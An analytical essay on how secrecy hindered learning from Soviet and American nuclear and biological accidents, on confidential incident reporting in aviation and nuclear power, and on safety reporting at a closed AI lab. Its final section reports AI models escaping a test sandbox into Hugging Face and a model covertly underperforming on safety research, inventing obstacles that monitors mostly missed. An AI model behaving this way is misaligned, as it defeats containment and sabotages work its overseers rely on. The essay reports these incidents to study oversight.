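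The chemistry was different, though. At Mayak, dried nitrate and acetate salts exploded after a long loss of cooling. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear-Waste Blast Revives Russian Fears*, staff at Tomsk-7 had added nitric acid to the tank, and the plant's director told reporters that the pressure destroyed it within six minutes. The fuel was probably a solvent for extracting uranium and plutonium that had partly broken down into more reactive substances. An engineer who had learned from Mayak only to keep waste tanks cool and wet would have seen no danger. The more general lesson, that mixtures of organic chemicals with nitrates or nitric acid can explode when they get hot, would have been useful.

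Secrecy probably did not keep this lesson from the staff at Tomsk-7. Managers at the Siberian plants may well have received the minister's order on the 1957 explosion, which named the cause. In any case, the Soviet Union had admitted the explosion almost four years before the accident at Tomsk-7, so the staff could have read about it in the press.

The effect of openness is clearer in what happened afterwards. The Russian regulator issued a preliminary report within three days, and American laboratories soon began studying the accident because their own plants used similar chemicals. *Reactivity of tributyl phosphate degradation products with nitric acid*, from the company that ran Hanford, looked for the substance that had started the reaction. Los Alamos scientists built a computer model of the tank, described in *Thermal modeling of the Tomsk-7 accident*, partly to find conditions that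 would have prevented the explosion. Foreign engineers could not study the Mayak tank this way for more than thirty years because they did not know what had been in it.

### Leningrad and Chernobyl

Soviet power reactors provide the best evidence of a lesson that was not passed on. The Chernobyl reactor that exploded on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a type in which water boils in channels running through blocks of graphite. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so when more of the water turned to steam, the power could rise and make still more steam. The strength of this effect depended on the fuel and on how many control rods were inserted.

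In 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, had shown that such a surge in one part of the core could damage the reactor. Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, two Ukrainian historians, call it the largest accident before Chernobyl and a precursor to it. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the agency's nuclear safety advisers, found that the operating staff at Chernobyl did not know the nature or causes of the Leningrad accident, and attributed this to poor communication between the organisations that ran the plants.

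After 1975, part of the lesson reached operators as a rule that they keep a minimum number of control rods, or their equivalent, in the reactor. Below 26 they needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut down. But Nuclear Engineering International reports that staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the rule was meant to help them keep the power evenly spread. They did not realise that with too few rods inserted, the steam effect could become strong enough to destroy the reactor.

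On the night of the accident, the operators let the number fall below the limit. People are more likely to bend a rule that seems to be about smooth running than one that prevents an explosion. The operators also had poor instruments. The computer was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the number.

The IAEA's advisers do not attribute the poor communication to secrecy, but a blog post, *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, states that accidents were state secrets, hidden even from the industry's own managers and operators. This would fit the way the industry worked. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran Mayak, was responsible for the reactor design and was used to telling people only what they needed for their own job. The Ministry of Power operated the plants. However, the two ministries could also have communicated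 poorly without any secrecy rule.

Other warnings did reach the plants. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania showed that the emergency rods could briefly raise the reactor's power instead of reducing it. Each rod had a length of graphite attached below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod started to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor, and the power there rose. The chief engineering organisation wrote to every plant with an RBMK reactor that it intended to limit how far operators could raise the rods. It never imposed the limit, and the matter was apparently forgotten. The flaw probably played a decisive part in the Chernobyl explosion in 1986.

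Chernobyl had also had its own accident in 1982, when fuel failed in its first reactor. The lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States were public, but the IAEA found that the Soviet Union had not acted on them either. Information was missing in one of these four cases, and the industry did not do enough with the information available in the other three.

Secrecy had a clearer effect after the Chernobyl accident. In August 1986, Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident through an unlikely series of violations. They did not mention the flaw in the rods, and the IAEA's advisers largely accepted their account. In 1992 the advisers corrected themselves. Some of the supposed violations, including operation at very low power, had broken no rule. A Soviet commission found in 1991 that reports to the government had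 identified some of the design faults by early June 1986, two months before the Vienna meeting.

Meanwhile, Soviet engineers were correcting the faults. Soviet officials told the IAEA that the engineers had redesigned the rods, cut their insertion time from 18 seconds to 12, and added a separate system of fast emergency rods. So for several years, foreign experts and the Soviet public had a misleading explanation, while the people who could change the reactors had a better one.

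### Hanford's waste tanks

Workers at Hanford, the American plutonium plant, had more to learn from Mayak than anyone else outside the Soviet Union. Hanford had 149 older waste tanks with a single steel shell and 28 newer ones with two. In the 1950s, the plant had added chemicals called ferrocyanides to make room in the tanks. These made radioactive caesium settle to the bottom so that workers could pump off much of the liquid. Many tanks also contained sodium nitrate. If such a mixture dried out and became hot enough, the ferrocyanide could burn using oxygen from the nitrate, much as acetate had burned with nitrate at Mayak.

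Hanford's staff knew about this danger without information from the Soviet Union. The Energy Department, which owned the plant, investigated in 1990 and found that its officials and contractors had known since the 1970s that the tanks could explode. *Danger of Explosion at Nuclear Plant Covered Up, Energy Dept. Probe Says* (Lippman, 1990) reports that they had neither told their superiors nor corrected the problem. A vice president of the company that then ran Hanford denied any plot to conceal the danger. He said that safety reports had mentioned one of the hazards, a build-up of hydrogen, for so many years that it had not seemed a high priority.

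The Department of Energy took a closer look at the ferrocyanide in Hanford's waste tanks in 1983, but it did so because of its plans for disposing of the waste, according to the GAO's *Consequences of Explosion of Hanford's Single-Shell Tanks Are Understated* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors. The department's study, dated November 1984, described an unlikely worst-case explosion with the force of 36 tons of TNT. The department did not release the study until the summer of 1989.

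In 1987, the department published an environmental assessment which claimed that even the worst such explosion would only break through the tank's air filters, and that people off the site would receive about as much radiation as they did from ordinary sources. The GAO found that the explosion would blow a large hole in the top of the tank. It also expected people to inhale more radioactivity than the department had assumed, because the caesium was probably concentrated in the explosive material. If 5 or 6% of that caesium escaped as fine particles, people off the site might inhale a dose of up to 7.3 rems, which could eventually cause fatal cancer in about one person in 160.

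There is no sign that knowledge of the Mayak explosion changed how Hanford handled this waste before 1989. That knowledge was available, at least in outline, because the Oak Ridge scientists had published the most likely cause in 1980. But Soviet secrecy made it easy to dismiss the idea that a waste tank had exploded. *Soviet nuclear disasters*, a blog article about Kyshtym, quotes a 1979 paper in Science by Stratton and others, who thought such an explosion very unlikely because engineers could calculate the heat from the waste and design reliable cooling. Stratton had himself collected accounts of criticality accidents so that others could learn from them. If he had had a Soviet report on tank 14, he would have had to explain why its cooling failed.

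The Soviet admission of June 1989 gave critics a real case to cite. That December, *Fiddling as Nuclear Disaster Brews* (1989), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, accused the Energy Department of failing to learn from Kyshtym. It also pointed out that the department gave the chance of an explosion for a single tank at its Savannah River plant in South Carolina, although 20 tanks there were at risk. Senator John Glenn compared Hanford with Kyshtym at a hearing in July 1990. The department's head of waste management, who had visited Kyshtym by then, thought Hanford was quite different because its waste was much cooler.

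He had a good point, because the highest temperature anyone had measured in a ferrocyanide tank was 57 °C, and laboratory samples had not reacted below about 230 °C. The GAO objected that each tank was 75 feet wide and had thermometers along only one vertical line, so there could be unmeasured hot spots. Congress passed a law on the tanks, and engineers spent six years analysing samples. *Resolution of the Hanford site ferrocyanide safety issue* reports that they closed the question in December 1996, after showing that the hazard no longer existed.

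No explosion occurred at Hanford, so Mayak's experience would probably not have prevented one. It might have led to those six years of tests a decade earlier. But the main obstacle was inside the American program, where people who knew of the danger did not pass it on.

### What the Urals doctors and farmers learned

The Soviet authorities learned a good deal about living with contaminated land. From 1958 they regularly sampled soil, grass and food along the track of the fallout, and by 2011 6,840 samples of milk alone had been tested. They also learned that deep ploughing, which buried the radioactive soil so that wind could not spread it, was of little use, because blowing dust mattered only near the plant and only in the first year or so.

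Their most useful measure was to reorganise the farms in 1963. They merged small farms into large ones that specialised in meat, stopped growing grain and vegetables for sale, cut back on milk and controlled what the animals ate. Strontium in milk from these farms fell to between a third and a quarter of its earlier level, and in meat by a factor of two to seven. Some of the drop occurred because strontium gradually sank deeper into the soil, but the change in feed probably helped a great deal. The farms could do all this without the public knowing the reason. Secrecy did weaken the simpler precautions, because people who did not know about the contamination kept using pasture in the closed zone.

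When the Chernobyl accident contaminated a much larger area of farmland in 1986, the Urals specialists were the obvious people to ask. Some of their measurements had appeared in ordinary ecology journals, without any mention of the place or the cause. Their farming methods would have been only partly suitable, because the main long-term problem was caesium around Chernobyl and strontium in the Urals. It is unclear how much of their experience reached the officials in charge at Chernobyl, who could not look up the full account because it was still secret.

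The doctors' findings took even longer to become public. Staff at what is now the Urals Research Center for Radiation Medicine in Chelyabinsk drew their first general conclusions about the accident in 1975, but could not publish them openly until 1990. Radiation experts elsewhere needed this research because the villagers in the Urals had received their dose slowly. Most of what the experts knew about radiation and cancer came from people who had received a large dose all at once, mainly the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

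International guidance assumes that a dose spread over years carries about half the risk of the same dose received at once. *Radioepidemiological studies in the Urals* (Akleyev 2021) concludes that slow exposure is just as dangerous. If so, the guidance understates the risk by a factor of about two, which may affect safety limits worldwide. That conclusion draws on decades of medical records and on doses that researchers worked out much later. The doctors could hardly have reached it in 1975, when many of the cancers had not yet appeared, so the fifteen-year delay probably did less harm than it might seem. But other scientists lost the chance to check the methods and suggest what else to measure while more of the villagers were still alive.

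### Anthrax after Sverdlovsk

After the accident at Compound 19, the Soviet Union stopped making anthrax in Sverdlovsk and built a replacement plant at Stepnogorsk, an isolated city in Kazakhstan. Officials had apparently learned not to make anthrax in a large city, but they did not conclude that they should make less of it. According to the National Security Archive, the new plant could have produced an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days, of a strain three times as lethal as the Sverdlovsk strain.

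Stepnogorsk was the plant that most needed to know how a missing filter and an incomplete logbook could release anthrax. Ken Alibek, its director for several years, had developed the new strain and should have received any official account written for the program's managers. Instead he learned the story from colleagues, some of it only after Nikolai Chernyshov, the supervisor involved, came to work for him. The lesson therefore reached the plant as gossip, around 1984. No official warning to other laboratories has come to light.

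No similar release from Stepnogorsk is publicly known. That is only weak evidence of safety, because the plant was isolated and a small leak might have gone unnoticed or unreported.

Secrecy also kept doctors outside the program from learning that people who have inhaled anthrax spores may need antibiotics for many weeks. When someone mailed anthrax spores to American offices in 2001, doctors could look up the Sverdlovsk cases. Ten years earlier, they would instead have found a Soviet article about skin and intestinal anthrax.

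Sverdlovsk may not have been the first accident of this kind. In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and killed three people. The army tested biological weapons on an island in that sea. In an interview reprinted by the National Security Archive, General Valentin Yevstigneyev described setting off bombs there to see what kind of cloud formed. Specialists still disagree about whether a test caused the outbreak, which became widely known only in 2002.

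If a test did cause the Aralsk outbreak, civilian health officials elsewhere should have heard that a weapons site could infect people. The doctors in Sverdlovsk might then have taken their early suspicions of the military more seriously. The scientists at Compound 19 had less to learn from Aralsk. They already knew that wind could carry germs, because biological weapons depend on it.

### Haste and blame

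Pressure to produce explains some of these failures better than secrecy does. After the fatal accident of April 1957, Mayak took the equipment apart, cleaned it and restarted it within days, with much the same vessels. Soviet planners compared three reactors for Chernobyl and found the RBMK the worst on engineering and cost. They first approved a different type, but switched to the RBMK because its equipment was easier to get. The IAEA's advisers concluded that the Soviet regulator was too weak to resist demands for more production.

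Officials at Hanford also took shortcuts during the war to build the plant as fast as possible, according to Gephart's *A Short History of Waste Management at the Hanford Site* (2010). Americans could later read and argue about the results, but some of the tanks still went without proper checks for decades.

Soviet and Russian inquiries also tended to blame the staff first. The ministry blamed two managers for the 1957 explosion, although neither could have repaired the cooling system. The regulator's first report on the 1993 accident at Tomsk-7 attributed it to negligent workers, according to *Russia flirts with nuclear disaster*, an article in the Australian socialist newspaper Green Left. The Soviet account of Chernobyl also blamed the operators. Some of these people had made serious mistakes, but blaming only them meant that nobody had to pay for new equipment or admit to a bad design.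 Valery Legasov, who helped investigate Chernobyl, later wrote that it was impossible to find a single culprit. The Loss Prevention Bulletin, a chemical engineering journal, quotes his view that the accident was the inevitable result of the Soviet economic system and of neglect by the scientists and designers in charge.

The evidence that people hid mistakes because they feared punishment is mixed here. The Mayak operators in 1953 kept quiet because they did not understand what had happened and did not expect to fall ill. Chernyshov evidently still worked in the program five years after the Sverdlovsk accident.

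Secrecy made it easier for an inquiry to blame the staff and look no further. The experts in Vienna in 1986 could not judge whether the operators' rules had been reasonable, because they lacked the evidence. The IAEA's advisers later wrote that an independent review of the RBMK would surely have found its design faults. Engineers inside the industry had already found some of them, but an outside reviewer with the power to stop the reactors could have insisted on repairs.

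## Reporting accidents to outsiders without publishing them

People living near Mayak and Compound 19 needed a public warning. A confidential account of what had gone wrong would have been enough for engineers at other Soviet plants, but no outside body was responsible for sending them one.

American aviation and the nuclear power industry both have systems for sharing such accounts without making them fully public. The aviation system publishes much of what people report but keeps their names secret. Nuclear operators share their reports with each other but not with the public.

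### How an aviation report travels

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines. Publishing the near miss might have prevented the crash, but so might a private note to TWA.

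The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA paid NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

Anyone can send in a report, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators. NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement* projects about 126,000 aviation reports a year. Airlines forward about 85% of these from their own reporting systems, so in most cases the employer has a copy before NASA does.

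Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and they may telephone the reporter to clear up a detail. The reporter's name and contact details are on a separate strip of the form. NASA date-stamps this strip and returns it without keeping a copy. The analysts then remove anything else that could identify the people involved, and NASA destroys the original report. After that, nobody can make NASA name the reporter, because NASA has no record of the name.

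The returned strip also protects the reporter from punishment. Under the rules in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may not use these reports to punish anyone, but it can still learn of a violation in some other way and put it on record. Even then, it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the violation was unintentional, involved no crime or accident and did not show the person to be unqualified. The person must also have had no other violation in the past five years, and must use the date on the strip to prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it. A pilot who has made a mistake that somebody else may have seen therefore has a good reason to report it quickly.

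The system is meant for hazards and near misses. It does not protect reports of crimes or accidents, which NASA forwards to the authorities with the names attached. Under similar rules, a worker at Mayak could have reported the broken instruments in the tank store before the explosion, but the system would not have covered the explosion itself.

When a report describes a serious hazard, NASA sends an alert without names to an organisation that can deal with it. After one such alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X on a stretch of pavement that pilots might mistake for a taxiway. NASA has no power to order such changes. It now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, though in February 2026 it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts. It has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976. It also publishes many of them, without names, in a public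 database and a monthly newsletter.

### What voluntary reports miss

These totals do not measure how dangerous flying is. Intake fell from 107,879 reports in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded many aircraft. It can also rise because people become more willing to report. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the reports.

The investigation of a collision near Washington showed how far voluntary reports can fall short. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, then compared pilots' reports with measurements from radar and cockpit equipment. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, presented the results to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*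 (2026). All but the first of the yearly figures below are converted from her monthly averages.

| Events near the airport | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes | 2020–2024 | 18 |
| Helicopters on two set routes within 500 feet of an airplane | 2018–2025 | 67 |
| Automatic cockpit instructions to avoid another aircraft | 2023–2025 | 180 |
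| Helicopters and airplanes within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 2021–2024 | 4,680 |

The last row includes a lot of ordinary traffic, since pilots near this airport routinely kept clear of one another by sight. The 500-foot figure is a fairer comparison, and it is nearly four times the number of reports. The true gap may be smaller, because the 18 reports came from one program run with the airlines, and ASRS and other systems held more reports. But nobody could have worked out the number of close calls from the reports alone.

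Better counting would not have been enough either, because the FAA already held the radar data but had not used it to track close encounters. Its software flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and its reviewers classified none of them as a near collision. Control tower staff had identified the spot where the aircraft later collided and proposed changes to the helicopter charts, but the FAA's air traffic organisation resisted. FlightGlobal quotes Homendy as saying the FAA could have used the voluntary reports "any time".

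The FAA both runs and regulates air traffic control, so it had its own reasons to keep traffic moving. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists among the causes the FAA's failure to act on recommendations and the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots' eyesight to keep traffic flowing. Poor data sharing was a contributing factor.

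Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had been setting off warnings in airliners' cockpits. A private message about the problem was enough to get one operator to change its procedures.

### Reports between nuclear operators

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission had concluded that the industry should set and police safety standards higher than the government's. Operators from many countries founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989, three years after Chernobyl and a month before the Soviet Union admitted the Mayak explosion.

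Both bodies pass on reports of events and send experts from one operator to examine another's plant. INPO studies events at its members' plants and sends the rest of the industry an account of those that could happen elsewhere. The *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in May 2026 with a section by INPO, describes the four levels of report that INPO uses today. INPO's chief executive issues the top two, and members can use the lowest as they see fit.

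A WANO peer review usually involves about 18 to 25 experts, who inspect everything from maintenance to fire protection and watch the operators handle simulated emergencies. Midway between these reviews, a smaller INPO team visits, grades the plant from 1 to 5 and gives the result to the utility's chief executive. The team often adds impressions that it cannot yet support with evidence, to warn of trouble before it affects the plant. Reviewers would probably be more guarded if these impressions might be published.

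INPO has made much the same argument. In 1991 its officials told the GAO, Congress's auditor, that publicity would make utilities defensive and less candid. They also expected utilities worried about public criticism to aim to meet the legal requirements rather than exceed them. The GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found that INPO sent its plant evaluations to member utilities and to one insurer, which the utilities sponsored. The NRC's inspectors could read the evaluations but not keep copies or base enforcement on them. Critical Mass, the group that had obtained the CIA's files on Kyshtym, sued for INPO's event reports, but in March 1990 a federal court ruled that the NRC could withhold them.

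This confidentiality sometimes kept safety problems from the public. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already told the industry privately. In one case, relief valves at three plants had the wrong settings, which could disable a safety system. People living near the plants did not know that the operators had been warned. The GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had covered the same problem.

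Even so, the public was much better informed than people near a Soviet weapons plant. Utilities must report significant events directly to the NRC, which makes those reports public, so the basic facts of an event usually come out even though INPO keeps its analysis and grades private. INPO's record is therefore poor evidence of how well confidential reporting would work in an industry that published nothing.

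### Why operators listen to INPO

INPO cannot fine a utility or close a reactor. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes its influence to pressure among chief executives, who must meet to discuss the evaluations of one another's plants. An executive can ignore an inspector more easily than a group of peers who run the same kind of plant. Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at the company's two nuclear reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

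These executives also have a reason to care about one another's mistakes, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. But they are hardly independent. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* shows that in 2007 INPO's board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities. They might be lenient about a fault that would be expensive to fix at every plant.

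The NRC and the insurer make that harder. Under rules from 1990, NRC inspectors had to read every INPO evaluation and check that the utility had reported any serious safety problem it described. The insurer covered damage to the plants and the cost of replacement electricity, so it stood to lose money if a utility ignored a bad review. Peer pressure might work less well without the NRC and the insurer. This may matter soon, because an NRC staff paper proposes changes to reactor inspections, partly in response to a presidential order to "reduce unnecessary burdens".

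### Evidence that the systems work

Nobody has a good estimate of how many accidents either system has prevented, and NASA calls the number unknowable. It credits ASRS with considerable input into a 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. This is good evidence that the reports reached people who write rules, but not that they prevented crashes. In 2025 the agency also received 640 public comments, overwhelmingly in favour of its reporting systems, though people who comment are likely to be supporters.

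INPO writes that unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer over the past decade and that far fewer plants get low grades. INPO assigns those grades itself, and equipment, training and regulation may all have improved over the same period. Every American nuclear plant takes part, so there is no group of similar plants outside the system for comparison.

Some of INPO's narrower programs offer slightly better evidence. Between 1999 and 2003, the number of main generator failures that interrupted power production doubled, and emergency shutdowns caused by generator problems rose from about two a year to five. INPO began sending specialist teams in 2004 and stopped once performance had improved. In 2016 it resumed monitoring after new problems appeared. The timing suggests that the visits helped, but INPO started them when failures were unusually common, and unusually high failure rates tend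 to fall anyway. The same doubt applies to its more than 20 visits in 2017 and 2018 to plants whose operators had been making basic errors.

### The hole in the reactor lid

INPO reviewed the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and the NRC inspected it, but its owner, FirstEnergy, still managed to hide a dangerous fault. In 2001, after other plants had found cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, the NRC asked operators about the condition of theirs. FirstEnergy gave reassuring answers and persuaded the NRC to let the reactor run into February 2002. Workers then discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressure. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC about past inspections.

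The warning from other plants had reached Davis-Besse, so the operators' system for sharing warnings worked. But the NRC relied on the company's description of its own inspections and did not examine the lid in time. In 2003 INPO started a program of visits to look for this kind of leak and corrosion.

The NRC had already learned a similar lesson at the same plant, Davis-Besse. In the summer of 1984 it sent a team to examine the plant's management, but the team did not foresee the equipment failures that later disabled the system supplying water to the steam generators. The NRC then switched to inspections that covered both equipment and management.

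### The working parts

Neither industry has a single body that does everything a good reporting system needs. Each combines several.

| Working part | American aviation | American nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| A recipient with no stake in production | NASA | The NRC, but not INPO |
| Protection for the reporter | No names kept, and penalties waived | INPO keeps a utility's results private |
| A deadline | Ten days to earn the waiver | Legal duty to report events, plus regular reviews |
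| A record the operator cannot alter | Radar data held by the FAA | Findings from the NRC's own inspections |
| A route to others who run the same risk | Alerts, newsletter and public database | Event reports to all members |

NASA protects a person who admits a mistake, while INPO's confidentiality mainly protects the company. A mechanic who thinks managers are hiding a fault gets little help from INPO's promise to keep the company's evaluation private.

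Protecting reporters can also make it harder to keep a reliable record. NASA destroys the original reports, so nobody can use them to settle a dispute about what happened. Aviation can manage without them because radar and flight recorders provide independent data. At Mayak, where the instruments on the tank had failed, a reporting system would have depended much more on what people were willing to say.

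These deadlines are short enough for learning from accidents but too long for an emergency. If someone at Compound 19 had sent a report on the day of the release, Monday 2 April 1979, an office with five working days to screen it could have waited until 9 April, a day after the first recorded deaths. Confidential reporting might have given engineers at other Soviet plants most of the information they needed, but people downwind would still have needed a public warning.

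The collision near Washington suggests that somebody must also have a duty to act on a warning and to explain any refusal. The control tower's staff had found the danger and proposed a remedy, but the agency that ran the traffic also decided whether to change the route.

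## Safety reporting in an AI lab that releases nothing

Aviation and nuclear regulators at least know which aircraft and power stations exist, but outsiders may know much less about a closed AI lab. The clearest example is Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field.

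No accident at Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is publicly known, and the company may well be very careful. It is a useful example because it has no customers, no products and hardly any public documents, and most reporting rules assume a company has at least one of these.

### One product, not yet released

Safe Superintelligence describes its plan in a few short paragraphs on its website. Its only planned product is a safe superintelligence, and it intends to advance its systems' abilities as fast as possible while making sure that "our safety always remains ahead". According to GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?*, Sutskever said in 2024 that the company meant "safe like nuclear safety", not the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety. But nuclear operators have to report significant events to a regulator and let its inspectors in.

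FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, a forecaster's profile from autumn 2026, puts the staff of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) at about 50 and its funding at about $8 billion. The company raised $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 and $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. The last figure comes from press reports, and Dina (2026) notes in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that neither company disclosed it. SSI did announce that the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year and that its research was now worth scaling up.

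In August 2026 Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, said the company's first language model was about to appear. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported this and an estimate that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress. No launch followed. FutureSearch gives an 8% chance that SSI will release or announce anything in 2026, and a 42% chance that it will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

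SSI has published no research papers. i-SCOOP's *safe superintelligence* also finds no model cards (documents that describe a model's abilities and risks), no reports from outsiders who tried to make its systems misbehave, and no independent evaluations. So only SSI can check whether its safety work is ahead.

### Accidents before a release

An AI company can have a serious accident with a system it has never released. For example, someone could steal the model's weights, the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what the model does. A thief with the weights and enough computers could run the model. The company would still have its own copy, so it might not notice the theft.

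A model could also act against instructions during internal work, and this has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its models had mistakenly broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. The models had found a flaw in the closed environment that should have contained them. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), a Chinese article about the Nvidia deal, describes the incident.

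Dangerous output could also reach staff. A researcher testing what a model knows about chemistry might receive working instructions for a poison. The company would then have to control who sees the test records and rely on the researcher's discretion. No such leak is publicly known, but a closed lab would have little reason to announce one.

### Which labs the law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the law most likely to apply to SSI, which has an office in Palo Alto. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

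A company can meet both tests without releasing anything, but SSI has no revenue. The money it has raised, about 16 times the $500 million threshold, is investment and doesn't count. Nvidia's revenue would count only if Nvidia controlled SSI, and nothing public suggests that it does.

Whether SSI has passed the computing threshold is not public. For a rough idea of what it would take, suppose that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a plausible rate for a good AI chip of 2023:

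- 10,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so 10²⁶ operations take 25 million seconds, or about 290 days
- 100,000 chips would need about 29 days

These numbers show how a tenfold increase could bring a company under the law, though they are not SSI's. SSI might also build something dangerous without crossing the law's threshold. Sutskever thinks that making today's models bigger is bringing smaller returns, and 余 reports that SSI is looking for a learning method closer to the brain's. If it finds one that needs much less computing, SB 53 would not apply.

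The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds but covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. SSI's offices are in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

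The European Union's AI Act mainly covers companies that place a model on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. The Act can also cover a company's own use of an AI system inside the Union, but SSI has no office there.

The US federal government relies on a voluntary arrangement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for government access to top models up to 30 days before release. If a lab plans no release, there is no date from which to count back the 30 days. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework, so outsiders cannot check whether it also covers internal systems.

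| Duty | What triggers it | A lab with no product or revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents (California, New York) | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Covered above that size, but these acts set no fine |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers (California) | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Covered above that size |
| Publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use (California, New York) | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Not covered |
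| Publish a report on each new model (California, New York) | Making the model available to others | Not covered |
| Assess risks and report serious incidents (European Union) | Mainly placing a model on the European market | Mostly not covered |
| Give the government early access (United States) | A planned release and the company's agreement | Apparently not covered |

It is strange that California and New York require every frontier developer to report serious incidents but fine only large ones for failing to do so. The fines are up to $1 million per violation in California, and in New York up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's attorney general might be able to sue a smaller company under some other law, but a lab without revenue has little to fear from SB 53 itself if it doesn't report an incident.

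### Noticing and recording an accident

A lab can report only the problems it notices, and some are hard to notice. For example, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles.

OpenAI tested models on matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI associated Astra's lower safety result with the model's ethical doubts and thought that, for many of the tasks, an open refusal would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, in which a model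 learns from rewards for its results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour. If people are better than monitors at noticing such behaviour, a lab with 50 staff is at a disadvantage. SSI also has no customers who might complain about odd results. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to serious incidents, but this requirement does not apply to a developer without revenue.

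Recording what happened should be easier than it was with Compound 19's handwritten logbook, because computers can record a model's actions automatically. Someone still has to recognise that a record shows an accident and keep it. SB 53 doesn't require an incident log. Its only record-keeping rule is that a developer must retain for five years any information it redacts from the documents it has to publish, so a lab that publishes nothing has no such information to retain.

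### Telling the people in charge

In a company of 50, a worried researcher can probably raise a concern directly with the chief executive, which is an advantage over a Soviet ministry. At SSI, though, the chief executive is also the founder whose research the company exists to pursue, so the person who hears about a problem may have the most to lose from stopping work.

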